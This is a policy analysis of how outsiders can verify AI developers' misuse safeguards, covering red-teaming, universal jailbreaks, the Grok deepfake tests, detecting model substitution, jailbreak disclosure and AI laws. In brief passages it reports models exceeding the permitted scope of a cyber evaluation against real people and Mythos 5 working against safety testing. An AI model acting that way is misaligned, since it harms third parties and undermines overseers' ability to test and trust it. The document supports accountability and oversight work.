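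A red team also can't measure how long an attack would take if nobody has thought of the method yet. Clymer and colleagues address this with the continuing search and the simulated collapse of the safeguards. This approach is fairly good for novices, who will probably learn of a jailbreak from places the red team can also watch, but poor for a well-funded group that finds its own jailbreak and tells nobody. The example safety case doesn't claim to cover such groups.

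The hardest objection to answer is that the developer chooses its own assumptions. If an estimate is the product of five uncertain numbers and the developer lowers each by 20% in its own favour, the estimate falls by two-thirds, even though each choice may look reasonable. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects something similar if regulators let companies release any model whose safety case satisfies auditors. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors will have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

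Clymer and colleagues protect the measured part of the argument from bias by requiring that red teamers own no shares in the company and earn more when they succeed. But a developer could still consult experts who are likely to give it low estimates. A government could remedy this by setting the figures for the number of misuse attempts and the damage per successful attempt. Neither figure depends much on whose model it is, so every developer could use the same ones and would have to defend only the evidence about its own model and safeguards.

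Westover's objection is also a stronger argument against making safety cases the sole condition for release than against writing them. A developer who doesn't write a safety case still makes assumptions about attackers, but nobody else can see them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that contested judgement calls are currently unavoidable, but still wants governments to be able to block releases, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

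### GovAI's proposed standard

A regulator may be able to see that one company's safeguards are weaker than another's without estimating expected harm. In 2026 the research organisation GovAI published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which gives seven recommendations that would make such comparisons easier.

Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and a false-positive rate on harmless prompts. They would also report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model remains afterward, because a jailbreak that degrades the model's abilities is less dangerous than one that leaves them intact.

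GovAI wants a separate assessment for each major deployment configuration. A company may sell the same model through a consumer app, an API and another firm's cloud, each with different safeguards. An attacker will look for the least protected route, so an average across all three would be misleading. If a universal jailbreak takes four hours on one route and 200 hours on each of the others, the average is about 135 hours, far more than an attacker would need.

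Developers would also have to say how their safeguards get stricter as models become more useful for biological work, even when they stay within one official risk tier. Tiers can be broad. OpenAI, for example, puts Sol, Terra and Luna in the same tier but says its newly added activation classifiers run only on Sol and Terra. GovAI would have developers explain how new findings change their assessment of the safeguards, which would make it harder to keep relying on an old test result after someone has published a jailbreak. The remaining recommendations would give vetted researchers access to restricted abilities, with extra oversight to compensate for the looser safeguards.

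The report also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results for the model, the access controls and the monitoring after release. A regulator could ask whether a deployment's level is adequate against a novice or a more capable attacker. A level is easier to use than a dollar estimate, but a lot depends on the rule for combining the results. An attacker has to get past every layer on an access route, so a strong classifier can make up for weak refusals there. But the attacker can choose among routes, so the weakest one should set the level for the whole model.

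Shared benchmarks bring back the risk that developers will train on the test. They would still improve on current practice, in which each company chooses its own requests, attackers and definition of success.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI collects its evidence in an internal Safeguards Report and gives the public a summary. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers. But outsiders then read a conclusion without all the evidence behind it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". That wording leaves open how much risk remains and how much would have been too much.

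OpenAI argues in the system card that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain, so an attacker who completes one step will still fail later. If an attack has ten steps and the attacker has an independent 50% chance at each, only about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. But the steps are no longer independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak like those UK AISI kept finding in GPT-5.6, because the same jailbreak can work at each one. The argument therefore needs evidence that bans, patches or monitoring would interrupt an attacker who already has such a jailbreak. A full safety case would state this as a separate claim, so readers could see whether any evidence supported it.

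Anthropic publishes risk reports as well as system cards. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted risk report from August 2026. The reports and system cards together run to hundreds of pages, but that doesn't mean they are complete. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

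### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said Anthropic paused because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and the pause will last until the company can improve them (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

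Anthropic is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The January date is therefore not a deadline for the classifiers.

In his explanation, Amodei doesn't name any test that would end the release pause. He mentions a standard but doesn't say what it measures, what score would meet it or who would measure it. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published these details elsewhere.

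The pause is believable evidence that Anthropic found its classifiers inadequate, because a company gains little by holding back products and announcing that its safeguards fall short. The end of the pause will be much weaker evidence that the classifiers have become adequate, because Anthropic will earn money from the new models whether or not the classifiers are good enough. Since its stock market debut on November 19, it has also had to answer to public shareholders.

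Anthropic could make its decision to resume easier to judge by publishing the condition for it beforehand. In the uplift model's terms, the condition could be the minimum number of hours outside experts must spend, on average, to find a universal jailbreak in the version Anthropic plans to release. Anthropic could also explain why that is enough for a model of that ability. It would also need to set a maximum false-positive rate.

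Amodei has asked governments for something similar. In passages from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Lifland quotes, Amodei (2026) proposes letting governments block dangerous releases, but only through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic's own decision to resume releases will be a judgement call against an unpublished standard unless it says beforehand what its classifiers have to achieve.

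## Checking a developer's claims from outside

A standard published in advance helps only if someone other than the developer checks whether the safeguards meet it. The check can go wrong even if both sides act in good faith. For example, the testers may attack a different version from the one on sale, or the developer may have trained its classifier on the testers' requests.

### From an agreed claim to a published result

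Suppose a developer has retrained a cybersecurity classifier after a jailbreak and says that fewer than 1% of harmful requests using that jailbreak now get through. A regulator asks an outside team to check the claim.

The team and the developer first agree on what counts as a pass. The simplest rule is that the classifier must stop all 299 test requests, which would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. But a classifier that misses only 0.5%, well under the claimed limit, would fail this test 78% of the time. If the team instead sends 2,000 requests and allows up to 12 misses, that classifier passes about 79% of the time, while one that misses 1% passes only about 4% of the time. These figures assume that the requests are independent, so they would not hold for 2,000 rewordings of 20 templates.

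The outside team writes the test requests itself and keeps them from the developer until the test is over. The developer then needs to see the attacks that worked in order to fix the classifier, but attacks it has seen are no longer a fair test of the fix. The team can share half of the successful attacks and keep the rest for the retest.

The team also needs enough access to attack properly, including a high limit on requests and an agreement about bans. Even if it has already tested a prototype, it has to test the live product on every route that users have, because the same safeguard can behave differently on different routes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a request to Fable 5 through the API set off a classifier, the tester got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Two honest testers could therefore report different results for the same request.

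After a fix, the team tries the attacks it withheld and new variations on them. It also sends matched harmless requests to check for overblocking.

Finally, the team publishes its report on a date set before testing began. The developer can read a draft, correct errors and ask the team to remove dangerous details, but it cannot veto the conclusion. A third party settles any dispute about which details are dangerous. CAISI's tests of Fable 5 did not end with such a report, so the public knows about them only from Anthropic's one-sentence description.

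### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | Whether an attack works on the live product, by that route and on that day, and how often harmless requests fail | Which layer stopped an attack, and how narrowly |
| Classifier scores | Which layer failed, how close each attack came, and what recall would be at another threshold | How long an attacker without the scores would need |
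| Internal logs | Which version answered, whether a flag led to a review or a ban, and how long that took | Misuse that no detector flagged, and anything the developer did not record |

Suppose a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.70, and two attacks score 0.71 and 0.99. A tester with an ordinary account sees only that both attacks fail. A tester who can also see the scores can warn that the first attack will succeed if the developer raises the threshold even slightly to reduce false positives.

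The developer supplies the logs, so the team should check that they include its own attacks, as with planted cases. It can also compare the settings recorded for its own accounts with those for a random sample of customers to see whether the developer treated the testers differently.

The deepest access is the most informative, but it requires a secure place to test. OpenAI writes that models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted scope of a UK AISI cyber evaluation that began on July 25, 2026. UK AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. An incident report from AISI describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation, and in October the institute described changes it had made to its test security. Few outside teams have the resources for comparable precautions. A developer therefore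 has a fair reason to limit the deepest access to a few testers, though this leaves fewer people who can contradict its claims.

### The GPT-5.5 fix that UK AISI could not verify

UK AISI could not complete its retest of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI updated them several times after UK AISI's six-hour universal jailbreak. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration issue in the deployed version kept UK AISI from verifying the final safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also mentions a configuration issue, but doesn't say it was in the deployed version.

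If the fault was in the product, users may for a time have had weaker safeguards than OpenAI intended. If it was only in a copy supplied to UK AISI, the product may have been fine, but nobody outside OpenAI had tested it. Either way, outside testing did not establish whether the fix worked. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had updated the safeguards after UK AISI's report, and a hurried reader might conclude that UK AISI had approved the updated safeguards.

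A short trial run can catch this kind of fault before experts spend hours testing. The developer gives the testers a few dozen requests that only the new safeguards should block, along with the results it expects. If the testers get different results, they have the wrong configuration. The two sides also need to reserve time for a second attempt.

A retest also has to last long enough. Suppose the fix had changed nothing, so experts still needed six hours on average to find a jailbreak, and their chance of finding one in the next hour didn't depend on how long they had already searched. A six-hour retest would then have a 37% chance of finding no jailbreak. An 18-hour retest would reduce that chance to 5%.

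### What Grok's makers said they had blocked

Claims about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were much easier to test, because anyone with an account and a photograph could try. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), people could reach its image tool by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread on the social network X, using a private chat inside X, or going to Grok's own app and website. In late December 2025, X added a button for editing other people's photos, and users made sexualised images of real people with it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children.

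X announced restrictions on January 14, 2026, Kapoor reported the next day in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). X's statement covered only the @Grok account, which would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. xAI said it was blocking such images in "jurisdictions where it's illegal" but did not name them, according to The Star's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026).

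The companies later told the Canadian regulator that the block was wider, covering @Grok from January 8 and the other two routes from January 14. In March their lawyers told Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, that strict safeguards had covered all three routes worldwide since at least January 20. Their letter appears in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). A bikini image made on Grok's website on January 16 would therefore contradict what the companies told Canada, but not what X had announced.

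Several organisations tested these claims. Nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports their results. Desmarais (2026), in Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that the non-profit AI Forensics looked at what other users had made. Euronews also tried a prompt of its own. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* describes edits of a consenting reporter's photo. Offlimits ran its own tests for the Dutch case.

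| Date (2026) | Tester | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | Reuters | Grok chatbot | Sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts |
| January 19 | AI Forensics | 2,000 user conversations | An "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity |
| January 20 | Euronews | Grok chatbot | One prompt, no image |
| January 26 | CBS News | Grok's app, and X for verified users | Edits still worked in the UK, US and EU, no count given |
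| January 27–28 | Reuters | Grok chatbot | Sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts |
| March 9 | Offlimits | Free and paid Grok accounts | A video of a real man undressing, and sexualised images of a fictional girl |

Reuters has the best evidence, because it reported how many prompts failed as well as how many worked. Grok complied with 82% of the first batch and 67% of the second, but with so few prompts the fall could easily be chance. Reuters ran the second batch a week after the date from which the lawyers said all three routes were safe. Based on that batch, the true compliance rate for prompts like these was probably between 53% and 80%. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all the identical or near-identical prompts, so blocking them was clearly feasible.

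Grok produced no sexualised image of the person in 24 of the 98 cases, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In the others, it gave no response, returned a generic error, or drew a different, apparently invented person. Counting all 24 as refusals would have overstated how often a safeguard blocked a request.

Euronews' single failed prompt is weak evidence that the block worked. If Grok complied two-thirds of the time, one prompt in three would fail anyway. Grok's reply to Euronews also included a claim that xAI had blocked such images, but a chatbot's description of its safeguards doesn't test them. The AI Forensics result describes what people chose to make, so it doesn't show how often Grok complied with requests.

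The restrictions had some effect. In an earlier AI Forensics sample, more than half of Grok's images contained people in minimal clothing, but by January 13–14 the share had fallen to close to 10%. Reuters also found that the public @Grok account was no longer producing such images in large numbers. X's narrow claim was therefore more accurate than the broader ones that followed.

#### Why xAI's own retest did not settle it

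Offlimits made its video three days after the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok allowed such images. The lawyers asked for the accounts, prompts, dates and results, and Offlimits sent examples. The companies then repeated the prompts and told the court that the version of Grok inside X refused them.

The court did not think the rerun removed the doubt, and it was right. A later refusal does not show that an earlier test was wrong, since xAI may have fixed the problem in between, or Grok may comply with the same prompt only some of the time. The rerun also covered only one of three routes. The companies insisted that Grok could not produce sexual images of children, but admitted that they had not tested prompts that gave an age under 18, because the law prohibits it. On March 26 the court banned xAI from generating the images, with daily penalties. According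 to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, the companies had not shown that their measures worked.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reached a similar conclusion in June. X had reported that its measures cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give the original number, so its report did not show how many violations remained. xAI provided no figures for Grok's own app and website. The companies refused to suspend the image tool pending proof that the safeguards worked, but agreed to an annual outside audit of all three routes, with statistics on effectiveness.

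Official checks have been slower than the reporters' tests. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, the British regulator Ofcom gave notice on February 17 that it would test X and Grok in February and March through accounts and devices it controlled. X therefore knew when to expect the tests. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on October 14, when the regulator narrowed its scope, Digital Policy Alert reports. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had filed three annual risk reports under EU law and that none assessed Grok, so an auditor who checked only what those reports covered would have missed the problem.

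### Is the tested system the deployed one?

Anyone could see the images Grok made, but some safeguards leave no visible trace. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that outsiders learned of Fable 5's initially hidden limits on AI development work from a paragraph in the 319-page system card. Testing would probably not have revealed these limits, because they applied to very few requests and those requests still got an answer. A developer could also secretly give testers stronger safeguards than everyone else, so an outside check needs some way to show that the system tested matches the one the public uses.

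#### Version records and unannounced tests

The cheapest method is a dated record of every change to the model, classifiers, thresholds and system prompt, with a version number on each answer the model gives. Software companies have kept such records for decades. An auditor can compare the record with the engineers' code history. Because the developer writes both, this method is good at catching mistakes but not deliberate deception.

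Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts don't depend on the developer's records. The team buys accounts as any customer would, uses them normally for a while, then repeats part of the original test. Spreading requests across many accounts is better than sending them all from one. If a developer has given weaker safeguards to 10% of accounts, a team with one account has a 90% chance of missing this, however long it tests. With 30 accounts, it has a 96% chance of having at least one with the weaker safeguards.

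A regulator could start testing safeguards right away using subscriptions to the developer's product, which are cheap. Staff time costs more. Identity checks also make it hard to open many accounts without the developer noticing. The tests break most developers' usage rules, so the team needs advance permission that doesn't reveal when it will test or which accounts it will use.

#### Statistical tests for substitution

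A developer might also swap in a cheaper model or a looser classifier after the official test. To detect this, the team records how the tested version handles one set of requests, then sends a new set of the same kind to the live product. The team then checks whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. Borderline requests work best because almost any classifier blocks blatantly harmful ones.

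Suppose the tested version blocked 200 of 400 borderline requests and the live version blocks 160 of 400. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. With only 100 requests in each set, the same ten-percentage-point gap could easily be due to chance. To detect a gap half as large, the team needs about four times as many requests.

The test uses well-established statistics, and its cost is mostly API fees. But it can't distinguish a weakened safeguard from a harmless update. It also needs a trustworthy reference copy of the model for comparison, which anyone can run themselves if the model is open-weight. If the model is closed, only the developer can run it, and the developer could change the reference and the product together.

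#### Cryptographic commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file gives a different string, and nobody can practically construct a second file that gives the same one. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its model, classifiers and settings on the day of the test without revealing any of them. If an auditor later inspects the files, matching hashes prove that they are the ones the developer hashed that day.

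Hashing is a mature method and takes almost no computation, but short secrets need some care. If the developer hashes only a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, an attacker can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches, so the developer has to add a long random string before hashing.

A hash proves which files the developer committed to, but not that its servers use them. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular answer came from the committed model, without revealing the model. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so this method is unsuitable for checking all of a large model's traffic.

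#### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets an outsider check whether a machine loaded the same version of the software that was tested. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from the test.

Recent Nvidia data-centre chips support attestation, and Apple uses it for the servers that run some of its AI features. For a frontier developer, the main burden is engineering work. One answer may pass through a router, a probe, a large model spread over many chips and a separate classifier, and each needs its own attestation. Otherwise a developer could prove that it runs the right model while the classifier is switched off. Every update also changes the hash, so a developer that retunes its classifiers weekly would need a weekly check.

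Attestation also depends on the chip maker and on physical security. Someone with physical access to a server may be able to extract the key or tamper with the memory, and the developer or its cloud provider has that access. For now, version records and unannounced tests would catch most of what a regulator has reason to worry about, and they would cost much less. Attestation is worth the expense if the developer has both a strong motive to deceive and the skill to do it.

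### What the Simula centre could and could not check

Most outsiders have only the system card. In June 2026, the Norwegian research centre Simula reviewed how much of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 readers could verify, and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or unpublished methods, and others require very large computing budgets or configurations that the public API doesn't offer.

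The finding is about benchmark scores, but the same obstacles apply to checking safeguards. A developer could easily remove some of these obstacles by publishing its scoring instructions and exact settings, though it can't do much about the computing budget.

Simula also objects to how the card presents bad news. The card reports UK AISI tests that found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. Simula found that the card gave this and other declines little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. It saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about test questions that leaked into its training data, though it still disclosed more on this than OpenAI or Google.

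Simula assessed the documents but did not test the models, which were offline at the time because of the export controls. Its review is therefore good evidence about what a reader can verify, but it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's numbers are correct.

### Who pays, who grades and who may speak

A testing firm has a reason not to embarrass the developer that hires it, since the developer decides who gets the next contract. A regulator could weaken this incentive by choosing the testers itself and paying them the same fee whatever they find, from a fund that all developers pay into.

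Public funding doesn't remove the problem entirely. UK AISI has no product to sell, but it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaborations, and a company that dislikes the results could offer less access next time. Legal powers of inspection would help.

Outside researchers whom nobody hired have more freedom but less protection than hired testers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the obstacles they face. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks themselves. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has a professional interest in more outside testing, but he also knows how developers respond. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to reports but dispute how serious the findings are and decide alone when to fix them.

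Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms cover "even resolved" jailbreaks, and OpenAI's cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company that the same jailbreak works on its model.

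Both companies also grade the submissions themselves, against criteria that participants can't see. A developer that accepts a report as a universal jailbreak has to pay for it and can no longer say that its safeguards withstood the bounty. Finding no universal jailbreak in such a bounty is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if an independent grader had judged the submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their criteria and allow appeals to an outside expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and public statistics would show how many times it did so.

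Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the greater openness to political pressure after the export controls, which seems likely, since biological weapons are no less dangerous than cyberattacks.

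According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but these may be for flaws other than jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

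Researchers who probe a model for harmful answers may also violate the developer's usage policy. Developers' promises not to take legal action against security researchers may not protect them, because those promises often exclude jailbreaks. A developer could fix this by publicly promising not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, stay within stated limits and report what they find. It could not promise immunity from criminal law, which would still prevent private researchers from testing whether a model produces sexual images of children.

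### Publishing without helping attackers

Developers have a good reason to keep some details secret. Anyone who reads a working universal jailbreak can use it, and fixing it may take weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Even after a fix, a full description may help attackers find a close variant that still works.

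A tester has good reason to withhold prompts, harmful outputs and the details of the method, but not the result. The tester can safely publish the model version and dates, the hours spent, the testers' skill and access, the number and type of requests that succeeded, and whether the fix survived a retest. The developer and a government body get the full report. The tester can also publish a hash of the full report, so that nobody can change the findings later without detection.

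Under a long-standing compromise in software security, researchers report a flaw to the company first and publish it a few months later. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports, organised fixes among the affected companies and then published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check who is submitting, grade each jailbreak by the same criteria, warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and let the researcher publish after an embargo. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occur in each model and how long fixes take. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

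The comparison with software depends on how fixable jailbreaks are. A software patch usually removes a flaw for good, while a retrained classifier may stop one jailbreak and miss similar ones. Google makes a version of this argument for having no disclosure programme, saying that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right, slow fixes justify a longer embargo rather than the absence of a reporting channel.

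A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models in one place, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It would also need protection from the influence of the developers it grades, because they would fund its bounties and help write its criteria. But a developer could no longer decide alone that a jailbreak was minor, and a finding against one model would be shared with the developers of other affected models.

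Routine audits are still rare. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which includes outside testing, and gave the other six companies between D+ and F. The panel found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", and recommended that Google DeepMind establish an audit of this kind. The grades are based partly on the companies' own survey answers.

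The annual audit of Grok may become the most useful example so far, because it must report how well the safeguards work on each route. The Canadian recommendation says the auditor must be qualified and independent, but not who will choose the auditor, whether the tests will be unannounced, or whether the public will see the results.

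## Laws that require evidence and punish false claims

Unless a law requires developers to keep records and hand them over, an auditor can check only what they choose to provide. As of December 2026, the EU and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Why a penalty makes a claim more believable

In the earlier example, 95% of developers with strong safeguards and 90% of those with weak ones would announce that theirs are robust, so a regulator learned almost nothing from the announcement. Suppose officials can inspect the test records and fine developers for false announcements. If only 30% of developers with weak safeguards would still make the announcement, it raises the regulator's confidence that the safeguard is strong from 50% to 76%.

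How well a fine deters false claims depends on its size multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would earn an extra $50 million by making a false claim that brings a release forward. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not outweigh that gain even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $300 million, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of detection were above 17%. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, though a developer caught lying may also lose customers.

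Penalties for false claims don't deter a developer that wrongly believes its safeguard works. They also give developers a reason to be vague, because vague claims are harder to disprove. If a developer says its classifier missed fewer than 1% of 2,000 test requests, an inspector who finds 60 misses in the log has disproved the claim. It is hard to imagine a record that would disprove OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.6's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

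### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53 took effect this year, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording.

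| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard evidence | Documented adversarial testing; under the code, tests of whether safeguards can be bypassed | A risk framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" |
| Who sees it | The Commission's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions |
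| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside assessment | Under the code, usually required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

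In both states, a developer can put the required summaries in its system card. If it redacts anything, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare what the developer published with what it knew.

Both states also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The penalties for false statements apply only to large developers, so a developer with $400 million in revenue is bound by the first ban but faces no fine under these acts for breaking it.

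New York has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for false information in a developer's disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not whether a classifier works.

The voluntary federal framework under the June 2026 executive order doesn't require developers to produce safeguard evidence, report incidents or accept an outside assessment, and it sets no penalty for declining. Officials therefore rely largely on developers' offers, such as Anthropic's promise of early access for government testers. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is still a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government can also use other powers, as it did when it put export controls on Fable 5.

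Congress may replace the state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would override them for three years. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect on safeguard evidence would depend on whether it included comparable disclosure rules.

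### Which failures developers must report

A developer that discovers a universal jailbreak does not have to report it under either state's law. Both define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
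- a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A jailbreak that could help someone build a weapon is therefore reportable only after serious harm has occurred. The jailbreak that led to the export controls on Fable 5 would not have been reportable.

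The definition also excludes most cyber misuse. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the developer has no duty to report it under this part of the law, however much damage the attack does. A false claim about a cyber classifier may also fall outside the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the second ban would cover it if the classifier is part of the developer's published framework.

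California's rules were originally broader. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm, added the good-faith exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. New York made a similar change. The original text published by the State Senate covered certain incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A universal jailbreak for weapons work might have met that test before anyone was hurt. The narrower definition spares officials many reports of trivial jailbreaks, but they also lose the warnings that would be most useful for preventing an attack.

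The EU's definition of a serious incident has a lower threshold for harm. One death is enough, as is serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, even if the model contributed only indirectly. Under the code, a developer has two days to report such disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must also update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. A new universal jailbreak could easily provide such grounds, even if nobody has used it.

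The two deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, so a developer could keep investigating and say that it has not yet discovered one. New York's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes stalling harder. Neither deadline helps with misuse that the developer's monitoring misses.

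The state laws are stricter than Anthropic's severity scale on one point. They exclude harm from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form only if the source is "other than a foundation model". Anthropic's argument that eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration would not qualify for this exemption. A developer cannot exclude a risk by pointing to its rivals' weakly safeguarded models or its own older ones.

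### What officials can inspect

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can first ask a developer for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

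The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers and penalties come much closer to making a developer's claims credible than anything in the American laws, because the developer has to answer specific questions and officials can test the answers.

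The Act gives the Commission access to the "model", and a classifier is a separate system, so a developer might dispute whether the power covers classifiers, although an evaluation of misuse risk that ignored them would make little sense. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation of any misuse safeguard under these powers. Its investigation of Grok is under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

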